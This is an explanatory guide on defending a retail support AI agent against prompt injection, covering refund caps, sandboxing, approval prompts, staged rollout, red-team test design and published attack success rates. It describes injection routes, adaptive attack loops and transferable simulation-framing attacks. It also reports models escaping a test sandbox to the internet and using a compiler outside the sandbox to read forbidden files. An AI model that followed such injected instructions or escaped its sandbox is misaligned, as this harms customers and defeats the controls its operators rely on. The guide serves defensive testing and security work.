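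The agencies also advise replacing permanent credentials with ones that expire when the job is done. For each email, the retailer could issue a credential that gives access to one customer's orders for ten minutes. A thief who stole it would gain little, whereas a stolen permanent password to the order database could expose all 90,000 customers' orders until someone changed it.

Saboo and Dong's agent also signs each refund record with a cryptographic key. If an intruder later changes $149 to $10,000 in the database, the signature no longer matches. But a signature only proves which agent made a request, so an agent misled by a prompt injection will still produce a valid signature for a fraudulent refund.

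An approved list should name every tool the agent may use and its version. A second list should name the systems the agent's computer may connect to: the inbox, the order database, the gateway, the courier company and the model's provider. Blocking all other connections would stop an injected instruction from uploading records to an attacker's website. In EchoLeak, however, data left through an approved service, so the retailer should also check what data each approved destination could pass on.

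Isolation separates the agent from the company's other systems, so that a problem at the support desk doesn't spread to payroll. The agencies also want logs isolated, so that the agent can't alter the record of its actions. Agents that write and run code need stricter isolation. Saboo and Dong run such code in a sandbox, a sealed environment, with no network connection and a five-second time limit.

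Even strong isolation can fail. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a test in which OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get from their test environment to the internet. They then accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. OpenAI was measuring the models' maximum hacking ability and had deliberately left off the usual safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how a support agent would normally behave. But it is still a good reason to limit the agent's credentials as well as its environment.

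### The $4,000 ceiling

The retailer now adds a cap of 20 refunds a day to its $200 limit on each one:

maximum direct loss per day = $200 × 20 = $4,000

This ceiling holds at any attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose thieves send 400 emails in a day, each claiming $200. If all 400 succeed against the agent, the gateway pays 20 claims and blocks 380, so the retailer loses $4,000. If only 5% succeed, the gateway also pays 20 claims and the loss is the same. Without the daily cap, 400 successful claims would cost the retailer $80,000.

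If the finance team still checks refunds only on Fridays, the retailer could lose $20,000 in a week. It could lose $160,000 over the whole pilot if nobody ever checked. An executive can judge whether the company can afford these amounts without understanding language models. These amounts exclude the cost of investigating the fraud and any refunds above $200 that staff approve, which need a separate cap.

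The cap can also delay refunds for honest customers. If 30 of them are due refunds in a day, ten have to wait for staff, and a thief who reaches the cap by mid-morning can delay everyone else. The retailer should set the cap using its own refund records and have the gateway alert someone when the count reaches it.

The calculation also depends on whether the software counts refunds per session or across all sessions. AWS's gateway can limit the number of refunds, but it restarts the count with each new session, according to AWS's *Temporal policies*. Opening a new session for each email helps keep one customer's data out of another's reply, but a limit of 20 refunds per session would then allow 8,000 refunds a day, worth $1.6 million. The retailer therefore needs one count across all sessions, perhaps in the payment system.

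Simultaneous requests can defeat a cap as well. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes three $2,000 transfers that arrive together under a $5,000 cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The retailer should count each refund when the agent requests it rather than when the bank confirms payment.

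### Data leaks need different limits

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) distinguishes harmful actions by an agent from disclosure of sensitive data. A cap works well for refunds because each one has a maximum value. The harm from disclosing a home address has no such maximum, and a single disclosure is enough for a stalker to find someone. Capping the number of emails wouldn't contain a leak either, because a single reply might carry thousands of records with the unrestricted lookup in the team's first proposal.

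The retailer instead has to limit what the agent can read and where it can send that information, so its threat model ties both the lookup and the replies to the sender's confirmed address. Even if an instruction hidden in the courier's tracking text reached the model, it couldn't make the agent send the customer's details to a third party. Staff will have to help honest customers who are inconvenienced by these limits, such as someone who ordered with a work address and writes from a personal one.

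Other agents must work with many people's data at once, and checking the recipient isn't enough for them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. Nothing appears wrong when the agent then asks to send the file, because it looks ordinary and the recipient is approved.

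Their remedy is a monitor that records which data went into each file and treats any file made from restricted data as restricted too. In testing, it detected 89% of 120 violations. When the researchers used it to block actions, one agent's rate of harmful outcomes fell from 43% to 5%. This is a large reduction, but unlike the refund cap, the monitor doesn't set a maximum loss.

Li and colleagues describe a stricter design called CaMeL, in which one model plans the work using only the user's trusted request and a separate model reads outside content. Each support desk task arrives in a stranger's email, so there is no trusted request to plan from. But the work is routine, so the retailer could write the permitted sequences of steps in advance. Li and colleagues consider this an open problem for agents that take on any task a user thinks of.

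### Human approval

The six agencies advise requiring a person's approval before an agent takes a high-impact action. People are poor at reviewing every action an agent proposes, though a cautious executive might ask staff to do so.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the one in the prompt, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't protecting their own systems, so employees guarding their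 company's money might do better.

Yan (2026) found a similar but less extreme weakness in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study of 113 people from outside the software industry who supervised a simulated agent. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Some of these actions were harmless, such as calling an airport to confirm a flight, but about a third of these participants also let the agent read private messages.

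Better approval prompts help people reject unsafe requests. In a study with 80 volunteers, Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt, but only 24% when the screen showed the user's original restriction, the relevant history and the combined consequence of the agent's steps. The median decision time rose from 16 to 33 seconds. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The study was too small to establish whether stating the consequence worked better than showing a complete log.

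A support employee who spends 33 seconds approving each of 400 replies a day would need three hours and 40 minutes, and she would pass her fiftieth prompt within half an hour. People often turn approval off to avoid this work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them and automatic approval to 80. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) adds that long use of automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. An employee who rarely assesses refund claims herself may become worse at spotting false ones.

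The best response is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its requests to take a single action. They may often reject plans for being poor rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them. Fewer prompts won't be enough, since most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Approvers also need time and reliable facts.

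A support desk might require staff approval only for refunds above $200, perhaps ten a day. If staff spent five minutes on each, with the customer's email and the warehouse record on screen, the reviews would take less than an hour a day. The gateway should tie each approval to an exact order and amount so that the agent can't change either afterwards.

The six agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An injection that causes the agent to pay a refund could also cause it to classify the refund as too routine to need approval. The gateway should block some actions outright, with no option to approve them. When Yan let participants write their own rules, they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. The pilot agent never needs to change a delivery address, so the gateway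 should refuse any request to do so.

An automated reviewer can help check commands. Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, far more than people did. But the reviewer is also a model, so it makes harm less likely without limiting how severe that harm could be. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Widening access in stages

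The retailer doesn't have to give the agent all its powers on the first day. The six agencies recommend increasing access and autonomy in phases and reducing them again after failures. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly advises starting with lower-risk uses and adding autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature. The support-desk pilot could have four stages:

| Working days | What the agent may do without approval | Most it could lose in wrongful refunds |
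|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Draft replies, which staff check and send | $0 |
| 11–20 | Send replies about orders and deliveries | $0 |
| 21–30 | Also pay refunds of up to $50, 20 a day | $10,000 |
| 31–40 | Pay refunds of up to $200, 20 a day | $40,000 |

The maximum for the whole pilot falls from $160,000 to $50,000. The early stages also let the retailer try out its rules. AWS's gateway has a log-only mode that records what a rule would have decided, so the retailer could find out, for example, that a rule would refuse many honest claims. Someone must then switch the rule to enforcement, because log-only mode blocks nothing.

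Each stage should begin no earlier than its date in the table. Ten days without an incident are weak evidence of security, because perhaps nobody attacked. By day 10, staff will have corrected up to 4,000 drafts and will know a good deal about the agent's ordinary mistakes, but they may have learned nothing about how it handles a determined attacker. Before the agent can pay refunds, the person who authorises the change should see the results of attacks on the refund tool in a test system.

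This caution makes the agent less useful. While staff check every draft, the retailer may save little or no time. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* gives a sense of how much checks can interrupt coding work, reporting that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. The staged pilot also includes only ten days of refunds up to $200, which may not be enough to show whether the agent handles them well. In that case, the retailer can extend the last stage or leave the larger refunds with staff.

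## How a prompt injection test is designed and scored

The refund cap limits what a misled agent can cost the retailer, but it doesn't show how easily someone could mislead the agent or whether the gateway refuses the requests it should. The retailer can find out by having testers attack a copy of the pilot as a real attacker would, a practice security engineers call red-teaming.

In a prompt injection test, the testers put hostile text somewhere the agent will read it, give the agent an ordinary task, and check whether it takes a harmful action. They repeat this with different text, often hundreds of times. The result for the same agent can range from below 1% to above 90%, depending on how the testers attack and how they count.

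### Turning threat paths into attack goals

The six agencies advise organisations to base their test scenarios on a threat model. A scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one that an attacker tries to make the agent do through injected text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition with 41 such scenarios. Each also specified a place where an attacker could plausibly put text and the criteria for success.

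The retailer can build a scenario from the disclosure path in its threat table. The ordinary task is to answer a customer who asks when her kettle will arrive, and the attack is in a PDF attached to her email. The harmful action is to reveal the address of an invented customer whom the testers added to the order database. The attack succeeds if any part of that address appears in an outgoing email or in a query to the courier company. Because the street name exists nowhere else, anyone can check the result by searching the logs for it.

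Testers should define what counts as a failure before the first attack, because a tester who decides afterwards can reclassify a failure as a near miss. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) set its criterion in advance when testing agents that read web pages.

Some test goals can be harmless. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) used random actions unrelated to the user's request, most of them innocuous. A model that refuses an obviously fraudulent instruction because it recognises the fraud may still obey a harmless one from a stranger. Testers could try to make the support desk agent track a parcel that nobody asked about. Success would cost the retailer nothing, so these results belong in a separate column from refunds, but they would show how readily the agent follows instructions in a customer's attachment.

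### Building a copy of the pilot

The copy needs the same model version, instructions, tools, permissions, filters and gateway rules as the pilot. Only the data and the consequences should differ. The retailer can fill the order database with invented customers, replace the payment system with one that records refunds without sending money, and hold all outgoing mail inside the test.

Testers sometimes switch off the defences around a model to measure the model alone, as Kurakin and colleagues did with Google's Gemini models. Such a test helps a provider improve its model, but it doesn't show how a pilot will perform with those defences on.

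Testers should log the model and settings behind each response, because the model named in the contract may not be the one that answered. In September 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing a new model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5.1. In one of the coding tests it reports, a safety classifier diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The result reflects what a customer would experience, but is weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 itself performs. The card also corrects earlier results for which a testing company had labelled the models' extended reasoning as off when it was on.

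Attacks should enter the copy by the same route they would take in real use. Chen and colleagues note that converting a web page from one format to another can remove or alter an injection, and the same could happen when software extracts text from a PDF. Testers should send real emails to the copy's inbox, type into the delivery-instructions field in a copy of the checkout, and return tracking text from an imitation courier service. If they paste text straight into the model, they may test attacks that could never reach it in practice or overlook realistic ones.

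After each attempt, the testers restore the copy to its starting state. Otherwise a note the agent saved during one attempt could change the outcome of the next. For the memory path, they first use a second email to check whether the false note had any effect, then restore the copy.

The six agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. The invented records should therefore look ordinary, because an order book full of customers called "Test User" would make an evaluation easy to detect. The copy must also have no connection to live systems. According to Anthropic's card, Fable 5.1 used a compiler outside its sandbox during an outside organisation's test to retrieve files it should not have been able to read.

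### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed test replays a prepared set of attacks. It is inexpensive and repeatable, so the retailer can run it after every change and compare the results. A good set draws on attacks that have beaten robust models. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, those attacks were especially likely to work on weaker models, but the reverse did not hold.

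Even a good set of test attacks becomes outdated, because providers can train their models on published attacks and a real attacker who fails can write something new. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defences of the system under test. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), in most adaptive attacks the attacker repeatedly proposes a batch of candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal and uses the promising ones to write the next batch.

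Software can run this loop. In Chen and colleagues' version, a program checks which parts of the goal an attempt failed to meet, one language model analyzes the agent's actions to identify why, and another rewrites the attack. The software keeps an archive of different strategies and periodically starts over, because repeated edits to one text tend to produce near-copies. It makes up to 64 attempts on each task. Kurakin and colleagues use teams of attacking agents that share notes and their best results.

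People can run the loop too, and Nasr and colleagues found that they succeeded in cases where an automated search failed. A person may notice that the support agent becomes more accommodating when a customer mentions a bereavement, an approach a program might never try. But human testers are expensive and vary in skill. A sensible test of the support desk would start with the fixed set to catch the easy-to-find failures, then run an automated search on every goal, and reserve human testers for refunds and addresses.

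As a further precaution in CAISI's own hijacking tests, its staff and their UK partners developed attacks on a random selection of tasks, then measured success on tasks they had held back. This shows whether an attack works generally or only in the email thread it was tuned for.

The test plan must also specify how much the testers know about the system. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internal workings, those who see its probability scores, and those who see only its output. They recommend telling human testers about every defence in the system. Security engineers have long assumed that attackers know the design, because designs leak and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails.

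Anthropic notes that its own adaptive tests can also overstate the risk, because they let the attacker practise on the exact test scenarios and try many times, and a real attacker usually can do neither. A high success rate in such a test shows how the agent performs under stress and doesn't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The gap between test and real attack is smaller for the retailer, because a hostile customer can practise on the live agent and read its replies. The retailer could have one team attack with only a customer's view and another with full documentation. If only the informed team succeeds, the retailer learns how much it is relying on secrecy.

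### Scoring what the agent did

The agent's final message is poor evidence of what happened. An agent may tell a customer that her order will arrive on Thursday after sending someone else's address to a stranger. To succeed in the competition, an attack usually had to cause the harmful action without the agent's final message revealing the attack to the user. Dziemian and colleagues used a program to check the agent's actions in most scenarios and a language model to judge whether its final message revealed the attack.

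At the support desk, testers should record separately whether the agent requested the harmful action and whether the action took place. If the agent requests a fraudulent refund and the gateway refuses it, the model has failed but the system has prevented the harm. The payment records, mail log and database show which of these happened.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) counts an attack as successful if its harmful effect occurs, even when the defence detects it afterwards. This is the right rule when an attack leaks a home address, because an alert can't undo the leak. The time until the alert is still worth recording for the incident playbook.

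An exact check can be too strict. Kurakin and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent calls the right tool with almost exactly the right details. By that standard, an attacker who asks for $200 and receives $190 has failed. The retailer should count any payment without a logged return as a successful attack.

Some outcomes, such as an abusive reply, need judgement, and testers often give that job to another language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how the judge's errors distort the result:

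measured rate = (true rate × share of successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes)

Suppose 1% of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 95% of them but also wrongly counts 5% of failures as successes. The measured success rate is then 0.95% + 4.95% = 5.9%, almost six times the true rate. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. Testers should also read a sample of the attacks the judge marked as failures, because some may be successes it missed.

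### Control runs, usefulness and false alarms

The agent may do what an attacker wants without any attack. *LongPIBench* (2026), which tests models on long documents, includes a condition with no injection, and in two of its tests the attacker's goal was still met in 2% and 3% of cases. If the support agent refunds the wrong order in 2% of clean runs, a 3% rate under attack is mostly ordinary error. The retailer needs to fix both the ordinary errors and the injections, but a filter for hostile text would address only the injections.

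The test must also measure whether the agent still does its job, because an agent that refuses every refund will resist every attack that seeks one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) measures the share of users' tasks the agent completes with no attack present and the share it completes when exposed to hostile text. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), a defence outside the model withstood an adaptive attack, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks in two applications and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

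A test should report false alarms separately, as the share of honest emails that a defence blocks or flags. Testing the filter alone is not enough. Chen and colleagues found that in about three-quarters of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had recognised it as an attack when asked separately.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. In Dziemian and colleagues' study, competitors made 271,588 distinct attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging after seeing how the agent responded, and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate is therefore 3.2% if every attempt counts and 12.8% if only submissions do. Dziemian and colleagues use the 3.2% figure, which is more natural for an attacker who can send as many emails as he likes.

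Another method counts the goals an attacker achieves at least once, instead of counting successful attempts. In one of Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. A report could truthfully give the success rate as 9% of attempts or 78% of scenarios. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%, because the first effectively had 392 chances at each goal and the second had one.

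The success rate depends just as much on the strength of the attacker. When Anthropic used a stronger automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios, the share of successful attempts rose from 9.26% to 56.87%. The rate therefore measures how a particular agent performs against a particular attacker, and it can rise without any change to the agent.

An average success rate also doesn't show how serious the successful attacks are. CAISI's five test goals ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, and their success rates varied widely. If the retailer's average falls from 6% to 3% only because the agent no longer tracks unrequested parcels, customers' addresses are no safer.

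### The effect of repeated attempts

A low success rate gives little comfort when attempts are cheap. Suppose each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The attacker succeeds at least once with probability:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding, the attacker has about a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 8 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Over a 40-day pilot, 100 attempts amount to two or three emails a day among 400.

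Even a test in which every attack fails leaves some doubt. The chance of seeing no successes in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the largest success rate that the clean result leaves reasonably open, known as the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact version for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect, and warns against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. The approximation works for samples larger than about 30.

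After 300 trials without a successful attack, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. An agent that truly fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about once in 20 tests. At a 1% failure rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The retailer would need about 3,000 trials without a successful attack to lower the bound to 0.1%, which would still allow almost a 10% chance of success over 100 attempts.

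The bound also assumes that the test would detect a successful attack. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If the retailer's testers search outgoing emails for the invented address but ignore image links, which carried the data out in EchoLeak, 300 clean trials may be very weak evidence that the attacks failed.

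### Why real attempts are not independent

Both formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Attacks on agents break these assumptions, so the formulas' results can be too high or too low.

The first formula can overstate the risk when some goals are much easier than others. Suppose a test has ten goals, and attacks succeed 20% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The average rate is 2%, so the formula gives an 87% chance of success within 100 attempts. But an attacker is almost certain to achieve the easier goal and will never achieve the others. CAISI found a milder version of this problem when it repeated its attacks 25 times. The average success rate across five goals rose from 57% to 80%, while the formula gives almost 100%.

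The formula can also understate the risk, because an adaptive attacker learns from failure and may improve with each attempt. Chen and colleagues' results show the formula erring in both directions. Against Kimi K2, the original injections succeeded on 0.59% of tasks. From that rate, the formula predicts a 32% chance of success over 64 attempts, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on 95% of tasks. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original rate was 2.05%, from which the formula predicts 73%, but the adaptive attacker succeeded on only 31%. Kimi K2 looked safer in the fixed test but was far weaker against the adaptive attacker, so adding a safety margin to the fixed test's results would not have helped.

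The upper bound has the same weakness. It applies to attacks like those in the test, but not to an email that someone writes after studying the agent's replies. If three testers each give up after 100 attempts in an adaptive search, the evidence is closer to three failed searches than to 300 independent trials. As Nasr and colleagues note, failing to break a defence in a test never proves that it is robust.

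The retailer should therefore ask for measured results at several points, such as the share of goals an adaptive attacker achieved after 1, 10, 50 and 100 attempts. If the share is still rising at 100, the testers stopped too early to know how high it would go. The formulas are still useful for quickly checking claims that a small test has shown an agent to be safe.

Anthropic notes that repeated attempts could also expose the attacker. But at the support desk, an attacker can switch to a new email address for free, and a false claim looks much like an honest one. The retailer should count on detection only if the test triggered alerts.

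### Fixing and retesting

Suppose the testers return these results from their adaptive attacks on the support desk:

| Attack goal | Attempts | Agent requested the action | Action took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund for goods that never came back | 300 | 24 | 0 |
| Disclosure of another customer's address | 300 | 9 | 0 |
| False "return received" entry in the notes | 100 | 6 | 2 |

The overall attack success rate is low, at 2 in 700, or 0.3%, but it obscures the failure of one control. The refund result is also weaker evidence than it appears, because only 24 of the 300 attempts tested the gateway. It refused the bad request each time, but in the other 276 attempts the agent never requested a refund. Because the gateway is ordinary software, testers can bypass the model and send the gateway thousands of forbidden requests directly, including wrong amounts, missing returns and two simultaneous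 requests.

The testers should send each of the two successful emails perhaps 50 more times. Because a model's output varies, an email that worked once may work on 2% of later attempts or on 90%. The success rate matters if other customers copy the email.

If the retailer blocked the wording of those two emails, they would fail in a retest, but a reworded version might succeed. The retailer could remove the path by letting only the warehouse system write the "return received" entry. In a proper retest, the retailer replays the successful attacks, lets the adaptive attackers try again on the changed system, and reruns the honest emails to see whether the fix has made the agent less useful. It then adds the successful attacks to the fixed set, which it should rerun whenever the provider changes the model.

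### What the plan and report must state

"The agent blocked 99% of attacks" is a statement that an executive can't interpret. The 1% could be one address leaked in 100 attempts or a thousand harmless parcel lookups in 100,000. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that readers usually can't correct this afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. The retailer should therefore settle the details in a written plan before the test begins:

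- each attack goal, its severity, and the exact event that counts as success
- the model version, settings, tools, permissions and defences in the copy, and every difference from the pilot
- the places where testers may put hostile text
- what the testers know about the system and what they can see of its responses
- the attack methods, the number of attempts or hours for each goal, and the rule for stopping
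- the person who can halt the test if it reaches a live system

The report should then give:

- attempts and successes for each goal, with the agent's requests separate from completed actions
- how success rose with the number of adaptive attempts
- how the testers scored each result and checked the scoring for errors
- results from runs without attacks, including completed tasks and false alarms
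- anything in the plan that the testers did not do, and why
- each fix and the result of its retest
- the full text of successful attacks and the logs, in a restricted annex, so that the retailer's engineers can reproduce them
- the test date, and the changes to the agent that would make a new test necessary

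## What published prompt injection tests have found

Before paying for its own test, the retailer can look at tests that governments, researchers and AI companies have already published. The reported attack success rates range from 0% to 100%, and two tests of the same model can give very different figures. Much of the difference comes from how hard the attackers tried. Newer models resist known attacks better than their predecessors, but attackers who adapt to a particular system still get through too often for a deployer to rely on the model alone.

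### The US government's experiments of January 2025

In January 2025, CAISI published hijacking experiments on an agent that ran on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public set of test scenarios from researchers at ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack, and gives the agent tools for each. This model was among the most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's own results.

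The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time in the office workspace. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time on tasks the attackers had not practised on. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that a criminal wouldn't need to know a company's set-up in detail.

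Repeating the attacks 25 times for each of five goals also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. One goal was to make the agent download and run a malicious program. These attacks often succeeded and were among the most damaging, because an attacker whose program is running on a user's computer can go on to do much else. CAISI had to add this goal, along with bulk data theft and automated phishing, because AgentDojo did not cover them. Deployers who rely on a public test set should check that it includes the harm they most fear.

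The model is now two years old, so 81% is not an estimate for any agent a company would buy today. But the rate rose from 11% without any change to the model, so an executive who saw only the lower figure might have approved the agent based on a badly wrong estimate.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, a group with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made a similar comparison for 12 existing defences. They tested ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its rules.

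The defences take four approaches. Some add wording to the model's input, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Others train the model on examples of attacks, and others use a separate filter to check its input or output. The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. One of them, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action again, MELON treats the outside text as the cause.

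Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defenses with adaptive attacks and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the developers had reported a 2% attack success rate, but the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

The results for one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, show the pattern across seven of the defences:

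| Defence | Approach | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Users' tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| MELON | Second run | 0% | 89% | 58% |
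| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The fixed attack was one standard text, while the search could make up to 800 attempts in each scenario, so the two columns reflect different amounts of effort. But a real attacker would keep trying too, and the search rarely needed close to 800 attempts. Where it succeeded, the median was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence, and a dishonest customer could send the support desk that many emails in an afternoon.

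PIGuard performed best against the attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as with no defense. A support manager would probably soon turn off such a filter.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed test can be. With no added defence, the standard attack never succeeded, but the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Spotlighting, a simple defence, reduced that to 47%, although results varied considerably between runs, and Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would raise the rate again.

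They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both people and software attacked, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. The comparison favored people, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario and the software had a single run. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the software. The crowd is still the more realistic opponent for the retailer if customers share successful attacks on a forum.

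Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar plan-first designs out of their tests because most of the attacks in their scenarios could not have worked against those designs. Their results are also not evidence against a control such as the refund gateway, which never reads the customer's email. They still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. The retailer could reasonably buy one to stop such attacks, provided nobody then treats prompt injection as solved.

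### The competition published in March 2026

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week competition in which the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents for $40,000 in prizes. The UK AI Security Institute and AI companies sponsored it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios and also had models in the competition, but participants saw only anonymised model names.

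Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the model results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly steady pace for every model, with no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

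More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored similarly on a difficult science test, but participants' attacks succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. Across all the models, the link between capability and resistance was weak and could have been due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training methods matter more.

Attack success rates also varied by type of work. They were 4.8% for agents that used tools such as email and shopping systems, 3.1% for agents that operated a computer through its screen, and 2.5% for coding agents. The support desk belongs to the first group, which was the most vulnerable. The order differed between models, and Opus 4.5 was more vulnerable when it controlled a screen than when it called tools. This is a reason to look for the figure that matches both the model and the job.

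Attackers saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew the exact action they had to cause. Because these conditions were unusually favorable, Dziemian and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as a forecast of real attacks. Each attempt ended after that turn, so the upper bound doesn't cover attacks in which a customer reads the support desk's reply and writes again.

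The scoring also lowered the published rates because, in most scenarios, an attack counted only if it stayed hidden from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, hidden or not, which is roughly twice its published rate. The 16% is the more relevant figure for the retailer, because its support agent's final message goes to the customer, who may be the attacker, so the attack doesn't need to stay hidden.

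### Attacks that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model from Alibaba, never worked on Opus 4.5. This is probably because a robust model already resists simple tricks, and the attacks that still work on it exploit something that language models have in common.

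One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that together succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. Each text presented the agent's situation as a simulation with its own rules. An attacker can adapt this kind of text from one company's agent to another's by changing only a few words.

These transfer rates are biased somewhat upward because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The sample of 44 attacks is also small. The finding still matters to a company with several models in one system. If the retailer used a robust model to answer customers and a cheaper one to sort incoming mail, an attacker could target the cheaper one. If an attack succeeded against the retailer's current model, switching providers would be a poor emergency fix because the same text might work on the new model too.

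When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. If a customer posted a working message online, other people could therefore reuse it with a fair chance of success.

### Whether current models resist better

Gray Swan turned the results of its competitions into a benchmark of known attacks, which it updates as it runs new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results on 1,804 attacks that had worked against a range of models. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1, compared with 6.5% against its predecessor, Fable 5. Among other developers' models, the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2%, and most were between 24% and 53%. In the tool-using scenarios, which are closest to a support desk agent's work, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0%.

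Google's models have improved too. In the transfer experiment, the collected attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

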